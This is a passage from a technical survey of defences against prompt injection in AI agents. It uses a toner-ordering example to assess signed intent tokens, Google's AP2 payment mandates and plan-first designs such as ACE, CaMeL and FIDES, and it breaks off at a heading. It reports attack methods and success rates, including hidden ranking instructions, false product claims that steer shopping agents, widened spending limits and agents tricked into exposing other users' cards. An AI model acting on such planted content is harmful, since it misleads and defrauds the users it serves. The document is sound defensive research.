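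The tool can't use the intent hash alone to check whether an order matches the worker's request. Hashing is one-way, so the tool cannot recover the worker's sentence from the hash. If someone supplies the sentence, the tool can confirm that it is the original, but it would still have to work out whether an order for $390 satisfies the request. The hash is more useful to an auditor who wants to know afterwards which request an action belonged to.

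A developer would also have to decide how to cover several operations, since the toner order takes at least two, fetching pages and placing the order, and the record has room for one. The code could sign a list of operations before the agent reads anything. But if the list includes creating mail rules, because the agent uses them to file confirmations, the forwarding rule passes as well. The code could instead create a new digest for each call, but if it copies the operation from the planner's latest proposal, every hijacked call will arrive with a valid digest. The record also has no nonce or expiry. The session ID prevents its use in another session, but a hijacked planner could still order toner twenty times in the same session with one digest.

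The code can also sign any arguments that are known when the user makes the request. These include the address, if the code can take it from the company's records. The code can't sign the supplier or the price at that point, because the agent's task is to find them. Any useful delegation leaves some fields open, and a signature made at the start can't protect a value that the planner chooses later. At most, it can protect a limit on that value, such as a maximum price of $400.

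For high-impact actions, Kale has the agent create a draft and then call a separate tool to commit it. The commit tool checks the session's state, confirms that the draft is recent and can require a person's approval. Kale writes that an injection may trigger the draft but that the commit step will detect the mismatch. That depends on what the session state contains. The commit tool can catch a false address if the state includes the office's real one. But if the state records only that the agent recently drafted a toner order, the altered order will pass the tool's checks, and only a person asked to approve it could stop it.

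### Workflow steps and company policies as intent

Some designs check each action against something that administrators wrote in advance, so they don't have to interpret the user's sentence. *Agentic JWT* (Goswami, 2025) extends the JSON Web Token, a common format for signed permissions. An ordinary token belongs to a whole application, and any agent inside the application can use it. Each of Goswami's tokens belongs to one agent at one step of a registered workflow. The company's identity provider, which already issues its login tokens, signs them.

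The standard fields give the issuer, the intended receiver, the scope and the expiry time, which in the published example is five minutes after issue. The "intent" field identifies the workflow, the current step, the agent that started the task and the agent carrying it out. It also contains the chain of delegation between them, a hash of the sequence of steps, and some context, such as the code repository the agent is working on. Another field holds a checksum, a hash of the agent's prompt, tools and configuration. The provider issues a token only if the checksum matches the one on file and the workflow permits the step. Each agent also signs its requests with its own private key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it.

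Here "intent" means a position in an approved procedure. If the office registers a reordering workflow with steps for looking up prices and placing an order, a hijacked planner can't get a token for creating a mail rule. If the workflow also has a step for filing confirmations, the planner may be able to get a suitable token at that step. The context field could hold the supplier, price and address, but software on the agent's side assembles the token request, so that software would need an independent source for the correct values.

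The checksum has a related weakness, which Goswami acknowledges. It covers the prompt's template, which the program fills at run time with the user's input and the results of earlier tool calls, so a planner that has just read the attacker's page can have the same checksum as one that hasn't. These run-time changes are difficult to distinguish from prompt injection, and Goswami says that the system's method for separating them still needs testing in a range of real situations.

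Goswami built a prototype around a group of agents that find and patch vulnerable software, and reports that it blocked every threat request. The paper leaves the full experimental results to a later publication, so the evidence is thin for now. The design is also demanding for developers, who have to register an agent again whenever its prompt, tools or configuration change, and register each new workflow before using it. They can switch workflow tracking off, but they lose some of the protection. The scheme is a poor fit for agents that invent their own plan for each request, although that ability is much of the appeal of using a language model.

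Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Authenticated Workflows*, sign the arguments themselves. Each call has three parts:

*Invocation* = (*Args*, *Policy*, *MAC*), where *MAC* = Sign(*K*, *Args* ‖ *Policy*)

*Args* are the arguments, *Policy* identifies the rules that apply, *K* is the caller's key, and ‖ means the program joins the two items before signing. The receiver verifies the signature, confirms that nobody has substituted a different policy, and then checks the call against the policy. The signature also covers a sequence number, which prevents replays because the receiver rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it processed.

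Signing a call's arguments doesn't by itself stop an attacker from altering them through a hijacked planner. The planner inserts the false address before the software signs the call, so the signature is valid for the attacker's address. The signature would catch a change made later, between the planner and the executor.

Rajagopalan and Rao use "intent" to mean that an operation satisfies the organisation's policies, and one of their examples shows how little the signature contributes against injection. In it, a financial report contains hidden instructions to read a file of credentials. The model's call carries a valid signature, but the executor refuses it because a rule forbids access to any path containing the word "credential". In their tests of 11 attack patterns, they credit policy with blocking ten and cryptography with blocking the other, session fixation, in which an attacker gets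 the victim to use a session the attacker already controls.

In the toner example, a policy could fix the delivery address, limit the amount and forbid forwarding mail outside the company. Those rules would stop the extra action and the altered argument without referring to the worker's request, but the $390 order would satisfy all of them. The policy language can also require an attestation, a signed record that an earlier operation finished. The office could use this to require proof that the agent looked up both prices, but the agent could still choose the more expensive supplier.

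Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system caught every violation in 174 test cases with no false denials, and that signing and verifying each took about a tenth of a millisecond. This is good evidence that the software enforces its rules with little delay, but weaker evidence that administrators will write the right rules before an attack. A missing policy adds no constraints in this system, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap. The paper's claim that an attacker must break cryptography, and can't succeed with clever prompts, is too strong because a prompt can still lead the planner to a harmful action that the rules allow.

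### Changes between one agent and the next

Signatures have a clearer benefit when a request passes through several agents. An encrypted connection protects a message between two agents, but each agent decrypts the message it receives, works on it and sends a new one. Jiang and colleagues describe how a compromised agent in the middle of such a chain can change a budget limit or an action's parameters while keeping the message plausible. The executor can detect the change if it receives the original signed limits intact.

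Limits can also disappear without an attacker. In the agent framework that Jiang and colleagues use as an example, each agent normally receives the whole conversation so far, but developers can configure it to receive only the previous agent's response. The agent then loses any limit that the response doesn't repeat. The draft also describes "semantic drift", in which successive agents reinterpret an ambiguous instruction until the final action no longer fits the request, even though every message arrived unaltered.

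Suppose one agent drops the word "cheapest" from the toner request, shortening it to "order toner from an approved supplier, under $400", and signs the summary. The next agent verifies the signature and proposes the $390 order, which fits the instruction it received. Every signature in the chain is valid, and the requirement can be lost this way without a hijacked planner.

Jiang and colleagues set out nine requirements but don't define a protocol. An agent that rewrites an instruction may narrow the authority it received but never widen it. The original constraints must stay attached to the instruction, because their meaning may be impossible to recover from the instruction alone. The executor then checks the actual call against those constraints, and nothing may bypass this check. The draft also recommends checks along the way, since an executor working alone notices problems late, but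 it doesn't rely on them because a malicious agent won't check itself honestly. It calls for logs that reveal missing checks, because a failure to request approval, unlike a purchase over the $400 limit, leaves no record of its own.

CONTINUITY, the system that Zheng and Yang built, is a detailed attempt to keep such a chain intact. Their motivating case is close to the altered argument. A gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and an adapter has to replace that nickname with a bank account number. A faulty adapter substitutes the attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is valid and the operation is still a payment, so a list of allowed tools accepts it. To catch the change, the executor needs evidence from a source other than the adapter that this account belongs to merchant 9. The system uses four main kinds of signed record:

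- **Root grant.** A trusted authority names the user, the agent, the task, the permitted tools and the limits on individual fields. The grant also has a nonce and an expiry time.
- **Envelope.** Each component along the route signs an envelope holding the action in its current form and the context for it.
- **Receipt.** For each step, a receipt holds hashes of the envelopes before and after and lists every field that changed. A change to a protected field needs a separate signed statement, such as a directory's confirmation of the account number.
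- **Permit.** After checking the whole chain, a verifier issues a permit for one exact action, which the executor accepts once.

A value from a web page, a tool result or stored memory can't fill a protected field until a trusted validator signs a further record, called a release, for that value in that field. This would help with the altered address, which came from a supplier's page and so needs a release. A validator with access to the company's records would refuse to sign one. An address that the planner saved to memory a month ago needs a release too. Without a release, the system refers the action to a person. This protection depends on an accurate record of where each value came from, and the prototype doesn't verify that its records cover everything the model read.

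The steered choice would probably pass. Its $390 price also comes from a web page, but it is genuine and under the limit, so a validator that checks those two facts would release it. Zheng and Yang say that a malicious planner can still make bad recommendations and that the system doesn't establish whether a trusted validator's conclusions are true.

To test the system, Zheng and Yang defined 32 kinds of fault, such as a replayed permit or a substituted destination. They created 20 variations of each fault in each of four areas of work, for a total of 2,560 attacks. None caused a harmful effect in the full system, while a list of allowed tools stopped none of them. The best partial setup combined approval at a gateway with a permit for the exact final action, but 65.6% of attacks still succeeded because nothing checked what happened between the approval and the permit. The full system also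 completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones to a person. Verifying a chain took a median of 4.21 milliseconds.

The comparison is useful because it shows how much can go wrong between two sound checks. The zero is less informative because the same people designed the faults and the defences, and no language model took part. They warn against reading the result as a real-world failure rate. The guarantees also depend on keeping the key that signs root grants secure, since anyone who steals it can authorise whatever they like.

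The grant's contents matter just as much, and CONTINUITY takes them as given. Someone must convert the worker's sentence into tools and limits before the planner starts. If that person permits every mail operation so that the agent can file confirmations and sets no limit on where mail may go, the forwarding rule could reach the executor with a complete chain of valid signatures.

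## Signed payment mandates under attack

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) fills the gap that CONTINUITY leaves. The agent drafts the limits on a purchase, and the user approves and signs them. Three studies attacked AP2 in 2026, making it the best-studied example of signed intent so far.

### The mandates and their names

Google announced AP2 in September 2025. It released version 0.2 in April 2026 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes five roles:

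- **Shopping agent.** It finds products, fills the cart and drafts the records that the user will sign. This is the planner.
- **Merchant.** It signs the checkout, which lists the items and prices, and fulfils the order.
- **Credential provider.** This is typically a digital wallet. It holds the user's payment details and releases a token for each approved payment.
- **Merchant payment processor.** It takes the payment.
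- **Trusted surface.** This is the screen on which the user reads and approves a record before signing. It must be ordinary code, with no language model involved.

The merchant, the credential provider and the processor share the executor's job, since each checks signed records before it acts.

A mandate is a signed record of what the user has authorised. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the credential provider and the processor. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits on a purchase the agent has yet to find, while a closed mandate covers one finished purchase.

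In version 0.1, an Intent Mandate recorded the user's goal, a Cart Mandate recorded the finished cart, and a Payment Mandate authorised the payment. The open Checkout Mandate now does roughly what the Intent Mandate did, and the closed Checkout Mandate does what the Cart Mandate did. The research mixes the old and new names. For example, *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests version 0.2 of the code but keeps the older names.

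A hash ties the closed mandates together. If *C* is the checkout that the merchant signed and *H* is the hash function, then

*checkout_hash* = *transaction_id* = *H*(*C*)

The Checkout Mandate contains the first value and the Payment Mandate contains the second. If someone changes an item or a price, or attaches the payment to a different checkout, the values no longer match and the purchase fails.

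### Who signs the purchase

With the worker present, the toner order would go like this:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart at one of the suppliers, and the supplier signs the checkout.
2. The agent selects a payment card and drafts both closed mandates.
3. The trusted surface displays them. The worker approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs.
4. The credential provider verifies the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token.
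5. The supplier compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed, and the processor confirms that the payment belongs to that checkout.
6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

The signing key in step 3 may belong to the agent's provider rather than the user. AP2 permits this if the agent can't reach the key, but the signature then depends on the provider having obtained the worker's consent.

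If the worker wants to leave before the agent finds a purchase, the trusted surface displays a set of open mandates for the worker to sign. These mandates name the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the agent then finds a purchase and signs both closed mandates with its own key. Whoever verifies the closed mandates also receives the open ones, and checks that the worker authorised this key and that the purchase is within every limit they set. If a verifier doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as broken.

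Since a hijacked planner can use the agent's key, the protection comes from the limits, and AP2 can express only some of the worker's request:

| What the worker wants | Limit defined in AP2 |
|---|---|
| Toner | Acceptable product IDs and a quantity |
| An approved supplier | Lists of allowed merchants and payees |
| At most $400 | A maximum amount |
| The cheapest offer | None |
| Delivery to the office | None |

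Developers can add new types of limit if they also specify how to evaluate them. A delivery address would be simple to add, because the merchant could compare it with the address on the order. A "cheapest" limit would be much harder, because the merchant evaluates the limits on the checkout. The $390 supplier would need to know its competitor's current price, and would lose the sale if it applied the rule honestly.

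AP2 is also somewhat weak against repeated purchases. An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. The credential provider and the processor may reject overlapping purchases, but the protocol doesn't require them to. As AP2's implementation advice suggests, a developer therefore needs to put ordinary code between the model and the agent's key so that a hijacked planner can't order the toner several times.

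### What the designers promise

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is "infeasible" and treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker. It lists bad purchasing decisions among the threats, and responds that the merchant's signature protects the offer from tampering and that the limits keep the worst-case damage "strictly bounded".

For the toner order, a hijacked planner could therefore spend up to $400 on something that costs $210, a loss of up to $190. This guarantee is useful and may be enough for many purchases, but it depends on the limits being present and on the user having actually chosen them.

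Mandates are also meant to settle disputes. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, an adjudicator can verify the mandates and receipts together and use them as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

Elsewhere the documentation makes a more ambitious claim, "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", and presents signed mandates as the answer to incorrect purchases by agents that hallucinate. But a worker who signs a mandate with a $400 maximum hasn't agreed to pay $390 for toner on sale for $210.

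### Steering the agent's choice

In *Whispers of Wealth*, the earliest of the three studies, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (January 2026) built a shopping system on version 0.1, with the user present and Gemini 2.5 Flash running all four agents. In every trial, the user asked for outdoor basketball shoes. A malicious merchant hid an instruction in a product description telling the agent to rank that product first.

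The agent followed the instruction in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. In ten trials without the instruction, no irrelevant product ranked first. This shows that the attack can work, but the study tested only one request and one model. It also counted a trial as a success if the product ranked first, whether or not the user would have bought it.

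Louck and colleagues ran much larger tests in September, using the unmodified sample code for version 0.2 with the user present. Their most interesting attack contains no instruction at all. The merchant's text makes a false factual claim, such as that the cheaper product has been discontinued and the more expensive one is its successor. The agent reasons from the claim and recommends the expensive product. This is the steered choice from the toner example, and it worked on most of the models they tried:

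| Model | Share of replies that recommended the expensive product |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% |

All 17 Google models in the study fell between 23.3% and 73.3%. AP2's sample code uses Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by default, and that model's successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the most vulnerable of all. Claude Opus 5 typically declined to recommend the unfamiliar brand, asked the merchant about availability or suggested a third product. A model can therefore learn to check a merchant's claims, but AP2 can't require every shopping agent to use such a model.

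False claims also seem to work on models that resist instructions. Recent Claude Opus models followed a plain instruction to promote a product in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios, although two of xAI's Grok models did so more than half the time. When the researchers rewrote the instruction as a factual claim, 27 models from six organisations acted on it in 71.8% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on the claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of scenarios differed, so this comparison is approximate. The gap probably exists because developers train models to ignore commands in outside text, and the factual claim contains no command.

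The weakness also appears outside AP2. On two unrelated agent frameworks, adding a similar sentence changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials. The choice never changed in the 30 control trials on each framework. Google's consumer assistant rejected the claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted the text into the chat. When the assistant read the same text on a web page, it recommended the expensive product in 12 of 12 trials, compared with 0 of 12 for the same page without the claim. These samples are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

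### Why every signature verifies

Suppose the attacker's page persuades the planner that the $210 toner has been discontinued. The worker has signed the open mandates and left, and the agent orders from the other supplier at $390. The verifiers would find that:

- the supplier's signature on the checkout is genuine
- both closed mandates contain the hash of that checkout
- the agent signed with the key that the worker authorised
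- the supplier is on the approved list
- the product is one of the acceptable toners, in the right quantity
- $390 is less than $400

All of these findings are correct. The attack happened earlier, when the agent was choosing which purchase to sign, and the signatures protect the purchase only after that choice.

Stricter checks on the same records wouldn't help, because if the $210 toner really had been discontinued, an honest agent would produce mandates with the same limits, supplier, product and price. To tell the two purchases apart, a verifier needs evidence about the offer the agent turned down, which AP2's mandates don't include.

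Signing a transaction doesn't show that the decision behind it was sound, even when the worker is present. The trusted surface would accurately display a $390 order from an approved supplier, and a worker who doesn't know about the $210 offer has little reason to refuse it.

### Attacks on the limits

The designers' promise of bounded losses depends on the limits in the open mandates, which the shopping agent drafts. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker could widen those limits before the user signs.

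In one example, a user asks for a camera costing no more than $50. One part of the agent compares the limits in a draft mandate with the user's request, but a careless update to its prompt has led it to accept deviations that the surrounding text seems to justify. A malicious merchant writes in its terms that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom" and that the payee will be decided at checkout. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 maximum and no restriction on the payee. The trusted surface shows both, explained as room for checkout costs, and the user approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the same camera.

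Every signature is valid here too, but this time the user did sign the wider limit. The attack needs several failures at once, including a weakened prompt, a quote tool that the merchant controls and a user who accepts the explanation. Aviv and colleagues recommend that the trusted surface display the exact maximum and reject any maximum above the limit the user stated. To enforce that limit, the surface would need a copy of it from a source the merchant couldn't influence.

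The camera example is one of five demonstrations in an August 2026 study of version 0.2. The researchers catalogued 48 threats across five ways of deploying the protocol. They scored each threat by averaging a standard severity score for software flaws (CVSS) with a score for risks specific to agents (AARS), both out of 10:

*Score* = 0.97 × (*CVSS* + *AARS*) / 2

The factor of 0.97 reflects evidence from demonstrations but not from attacks on real deployments. Planting misleading text before the user signs scored 8.3 and 6.5 on the two scales, giving an overall score of 7.2. Eight of the 48 threats reached the high-risk threshold of 7.0 in at least one type of deployment.

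Eight outside experts rated a sample of the threats with the same rubric and reached the same severity band in 111 of 120 ratings. This is good evidence that the scoring is consistent, but it doesn't show that the attacks often succeed. The researchers built their own deployment of AP2 because no complete public one existed, and they report no success rates. To check the catalogue, they ran an automated threat-modelling tool that used GPT-5.3 on the same designs. It fully or partly identified 32 of the 48 threats and found no new ones.

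Some of the other demonstrations attack information that the mandates don't protect. In one, a shopping agent accepts a look-alike identifier for AP2 and falls back to version 0.1, which lacks the newer version's protection against replays. In another, a fraudster with a stolen card runs the shopping agent and reports a falsely low risk score. The credential provider accepts the score, and the payment processor skips the extra identity check.

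### Attacks on payment details and carts

The agent also handles sensitive data before any mandate exists. To offer the user a choice of cards, it requests a list of them from the credential provider. In AP2's sample code, the agent identifies the user by email address, so a hijacked agent can supply someone else's.

In a test by Debi and colleagues, a malicious user typed the request, and the system exposed another person's data in 2 of 10 trials and made a partial attempt in 3 more. With so few trials, the true exposure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 51%. Louck and colleagues instead put the instruction in a merchant's product description, where an honest user could trigger it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite looked up the victim's cards in 90% of 50 trials. The researchers had refined their wording over three rounds, raising the rate from 32% to 60% and then 90%, so a less persistent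 attacker would do worse.

This is a confused deputy problem. The ordinary fix is for the credential provider to check that the account belongs to the logged-in user, whatever address the agent supplies. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug and was working on a fix when the paper was written.

The remaining attack in the September study changes the cart itself, for instance by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment. It succeeded in 56% of 50 trials on the same model. AP2's limits are much more useful against this attack. In a related test, the researchers applied two of them, a list of allowed payees and a maximum equal to the displayed price, to altered purchases from 27 models. The limits blocked all 634 redirected payments and all 534 inflated prices. They missed all 597 extra items because the total hadn't changed. AP2's limit on product IDs and quantities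 should catch the extra items, but the test didn't include it.

These results support the designers' position as long as someone sets the limits. The sample agent for purchases made with the user present sets no limits, and Louck and colleagues criticise this. Their criticism is only partly fair, because in that mode AP2 relies on the user to approve the finished purchase.

### Binding the cart to the merchant's listing

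Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, short for AP2 Verified-Intent Protection. It mostly ignores the wording of the merchant's text and checks the records around the purchase:

- **Payment details.** The agent can no longer name a user. It supplies a session ID, and the credential provider works out whose session it is. The provider returns a token that works once, for one cart and one merchant.
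- **Cart.** When the merchant displays its products, the agent's side saves each product ID, price and currency. The signed cart must match this saved listing, its total must equal the sum of its lines, and the quantity can't exceed what the user requested.
- **Payee.** The payment must go to the merchant that displayed the product.
- **Extra spending.** If the user set no budget and the agent chose something more expensive than the cheapest match, the user has to confirm the purchase.

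The checks on payment details, carts and payees stopped the attacks they were designed for, and the researchers measured no false denials. Checking a cart takes about 0.04 milliseconds, and the full process takes roughly 20 milliseconds without calling a language model. A-VIP also scans merchants' text for suspicious instructions, but this scanner is weaker, and the researchers treat it as a secondary measure. It wrongly flagged 12% of harmless text in a stress test, and attackers who could see its verdicts got 79% of their cart-changing instructions past it.

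The defence relies on an honest shopping agent to save the listing, but AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker. If a hijacked planner could write the saved listing, it could make the listing match a fraudulent cart. To prevent this, ordinary code outside the model would have to save the listing directly from the merchant's response.

As expected, the cart checks accepted all 68 steered purchases that the researchers gave them, because each cart contained a real product at its displayed price. The spending rule flagged all 68. The rule is promising because it uses the price of the offer that the agent rejected, which is missing from the mandates. But it also interrupts honest users. In 24 legitimate requests where the more expensive product was the right choice, it triggered a confirmation request for all 16 without a budget and none of the 8 with one.

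The rule treats the toner request's $400 maximum as permission to spend up to $400, so the $390 order goes through without the user being asked to confirm it. Louck and colleagues write that stating a budget removes unnecessary prompts without reducing protection, but here it does reduce protection. In one passage of the paper, the user must confirm purchases made under a generous budget, but the rule's definition and its test both skip that step. A better rule would still compare prices whenever the user asked for the cheapest offer.

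The three attacks on the toner order would fare as follows, assuming the worker signed the limits in advance:

| Attack | AP2's defined limits | A-VIP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra action | Don't apply, because a mail rule isn't a payment | Doesn't apply |
| Altered argument | Pass, because none covers the delivery address | Passes, for the same reason |
| Steered choice | Pass | Passes without a prompt |

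A payment protocol can't be expected to prevent unwanted actions in a mailbox, but AP2's product limit and A-VIP's cart check should each block an extra purchase in the same cart. A-VIP still can't detect a product that an attacker promotes at the lowest price, or an unwanted accessory that the merchant sells as part of a single item.

### Records for disputes and protection against replay

In March 2026, Mastercard released Verifiable Intent, an open standard developed with Google. As Louck and colleagues describe it, the standard produces proof of what the user authorised, which helps resolve a dispute after payment but doesn't prevent a bad purchase. Such proof would help the office if a supplier charged more than the agreed price. It might work against the office after the steered choice, because an accurate record would show that the worker had authorised up to $400 at either supplier.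 To win that dispute, the office would probably need separate evidence that the $210 offer was available at the time.

Zero-Trust Runtime Verification (ZTRV), a scheme by Lan and colleagues, is designed to prevent the reuse of mandates. According to Aviv and colleagues, Lan's team had found that an attacker could reuse an AP2 version 0.1 mandate or attach it to a different transaction without detection. ZTRV ties each mandate to its context with a single-use nonce, which takes about 3.8 milliseconds. AP2 version 0.2 has since added its own defences against replay. ZTRV would stop a replay of the $390 toner order but not the first order, because its nonce is valid. Its designers explicitly leave attacks on the agent's reasoning out of scope.

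## Setting the limits before untrusted content is read

In the camera purchase, the merchant could raise the spending limit because the shopping agent read the merchant's terms before it drafted the mandate. Several designs reverse that order by deriving a plan, or limits on a plan, from the user's request alone. The executor then holds the agent to them, whatever the agent reads later. An attacker who can only write on web pages can't influence a decision the program made before it fetched any pages.

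### Planning from the request alone

*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a simple version that works alongside an ordinary agent. An isolated planner *P* receives only the user's instruction *I* and the tool definitions *T*, and returns a set of reference actions:

*S* = *P*(*I*, *T*) = {*a*₁, *a*₂, …, *a*ₖ}

The ordinary agent still reads outside content. When it attempts an action, PlanGuard looks for a match in *S*. A model may write the same argument differently from one run to the next, such as "last_week" and "lastweek", so a language model judges actions that nearly match. The reference set for the toner request would contain no mail rule, so the forwarding rule would match nothing.

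The design has weak points. The judging model relies partly on the agent's declared intent, and the isolated planner reads tool definitions, which may be hostile. The planner also can't determine in advance which supplier will be cheaper, so it must either pick one without that information or leave the supplier open in its reference purchase.

It is hard to say what such a design should guarantee, because nobody can list everything an injection might cause. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proposes comparing the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and run-time monitor, but whose model never obeys untrusted content. A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. The task's behaviour without an injection serves as the policy, so nobody has to write one for each task.

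This standard can miss false claims, such as a claim that the $210 toner is discontinued. Both agents might believe it and order toner at $390, so the comparison would show no difference.

### How ACE builds and enforces a plan

*ACE*, a paper by Li, Mallick and colleagues for the NDSS security conference in February 2026, assumes that the attacker controls some of the tools, called apps in the paper. The researchers first attacked IsolateGPT, an earlier system that ran each app in isolation but let its planner read the apps' descriptions. In their test, a user wanted to compare fares from two ride services, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description contained an instruction for the planner to leave out MetroHail, and the user saw only QuickRide's fare. In another attack, QuickRide's output led the system to report an inflated fare for MetroHail.

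ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute. It handles a request as follows:

1. **Abstract plan.** A language model sees the user's request and, optionally, a description of the working environment from a trusted source. It doesn't know which apps are installed. It invents the apps it would like to have, giving each a name, a description and types for its inputs and outputs. It then writes a short program that uses them, in a restricted form of Python that allows branches and simple loops.
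2. **Mapping to real tools.** ACE looks for an installed app that can do the job of each invented one. It first discards apps whose descriptions are too dissimilar, and a language model then judges each remaining pair separately. Because the model never weighs two installed apps against each other, one app's description can't talk it out of using another.
3. **Static check.** Before anything runs, ordinary code traces where the program would send information. Every app has a clearance, and every variable has a label that becomes more restrictive as sensitive data flows into it.
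4. **Enforced execution.** The program runs in a container that can't call apps directly. It asks an orchestrator, which starts each app in its own container with only the privileges it needs and checks that the output has the right type.

For an app *f* with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the static check requires that

label(*x*₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(*x*ₙ) ⊑ label(*f*)

The symbol ⊔ combines labels into one that is at least as restrictive as each of them, and ⊑ means "may flow into". If a plan loads bank details and passes them to an email app cleared only for personal data, the check fails. ACE then looks for a different mapping and stops if none is safe. The check also follows branches, because a program that tests a secret and writes 0 or 1 depending on the result reveals part of the secret.

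In the fare example, the plan requests a price from each app. When QuickRide returns a paragraph of instructions, ACE records a type error for that app and still reports MetroHail's real fare. No model reads the paragraph to decide what to do next.

ACE ran none of the attackers' apps in 1,054 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it ran an attacker's app in 3 of 2,000 trials. Li and colleagues don't count these as violations because each app suited the user's task. But these trials show that an attacker can still offer an app that fits the plan and then return false data. The security score measured only whether an attacker's app ran, so it would miss a wrong address sent through a legitimate app.

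How many tasks ACE could still complete depended on the model. It called the expected app in 84% of InjecAgent cases with GPT-4o and about 60% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Qwen 2.5. In a more demanding test from LangChain, a maker of agent software, ACE with GPT-4.1 got the final result right 80% to 95% of the time across three sets of tasks. Matching invented apps to real ones gets expensive as the number of apps grows, with the average cost per request rising from $0.01 with one tool to $0.27 with 26.

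ACE handles only single requests so far. Li and colleagues also do not formally guarantee that its privacy checks are sound, because Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse fully.

### The toner order as a fixed plan

Suppose the trusted description of the environment names the two approved suppliers and gives the office's address. ACE's planner might then write this program:

```python
def main():
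    price_a: float = PriceFinder(supplier="A", item="toner")
    price_b: float = PriceFinder(supplier="B", item="toner")
    choice: str = "A"
    price: float = price_a
    if price_b < price_a:
        choice = "B"
        price = price_b
    if price <= 400:
        OrderPlacer(supplier=choice, item="toner",
                    total=price, ship_to="the office's address")
    return choice
```

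The extra action fails because the program has no step that accesses the mailbox. The planted review can describe mail forwarding as a condition of sale, but ACE accepts only a number from the price finder. The altered argument fails too, because the planner wrote the address into the program before the agent fetched any page.

Steering the choice becomes harder because the program compares prices by arithmetic, so a paragraph praising the $390 toner has no effect. However, if the price finder uses a language model to read the suppliers' pages, planted text could make it return $410 for the $210 toner. Since $410 is a valid number, the program would accept it and order the $390 toner. A structured price list that ordinary code can read would remove this weakness, although a dishonest supplier could still publish a false price.

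The program is also rigid. If supplier A is out of stock and the planner didn't write a branch for that, the order fails, whereas an ordinary agent would try supplier B.

### CaMeL's separation of planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in March 2025, also has a model write a program from the request. It builds on Willison's 2023 Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and a quarantined model reads untrusted content. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that CaMeL puts untrusted tool results into variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or to the quarantined model, but never sees its contents. A custom Python interpreter controls where the data may go.

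For the toner order, the planning model would write an instruction to extract the price from whatever page is stored in one variable. The quarantined model would read the page and put its answer in another variable. If the page hijacks the quarantined model, the attacker gains little because that model has no tools, but the model can still return a wrong price, as the price finder could in ACE.

CaMeL trusts its tools, whereas ACE treats any installed app as a possible attacker. Both designs also prevent some useful behaviour. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan can't depend on what its tools return. They report that strict designs of this kind have cut task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks.

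### How FIDES passes labels from data to decisions

A group at Microsoft took a more flexible approach. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the planner choose each step as it goes but record how far untrusted content could have influenced it. Their system, FIDES, gives every piece of data an integrity label, either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Anything that depends on both kinds is untrusted:

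T ⊔ U = U

The user's message starts with the label "trusted". When a supplier's page enters the conversation, the whole conversation becomes untrusted. The model's next output depends on that conversation, so the output and any tool call in it are also untrusted. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy permits a consequential action, such as sending money, only if the decision to call the tool and all its arguments are trusted.

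This would block the forwarding rule without any component having to identify it as malicious. It would also block the legitimate $210 order, because the planner had to read a supplier's page before placing it.

FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted results from the planner in variables, as CaMeL does. If a user asks for three emails to go to a colleague, the planner can request the emails and forward the variable that holds them without seeing their text. The decision to send stays trusted even though the message isn't. A policy can then require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message.

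When the planner needs to learn something from untrusted content, it can ask a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction. For example, the planner could ask whether an email requests a meeting and, if the answer is yes, have the quarantined model copy the details straight into the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could allow consequential actions after such a limited answer.

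In the toner example, the planner could ask which supplier is cheaper and accept only "A" or "B". The attacker could no longer get a mail rule or a new address through to the planner, but could still steer the choice of supplier, because that takes only one bit. Limiting how much information gets through therefore doesn't limit the harm it can do.

### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

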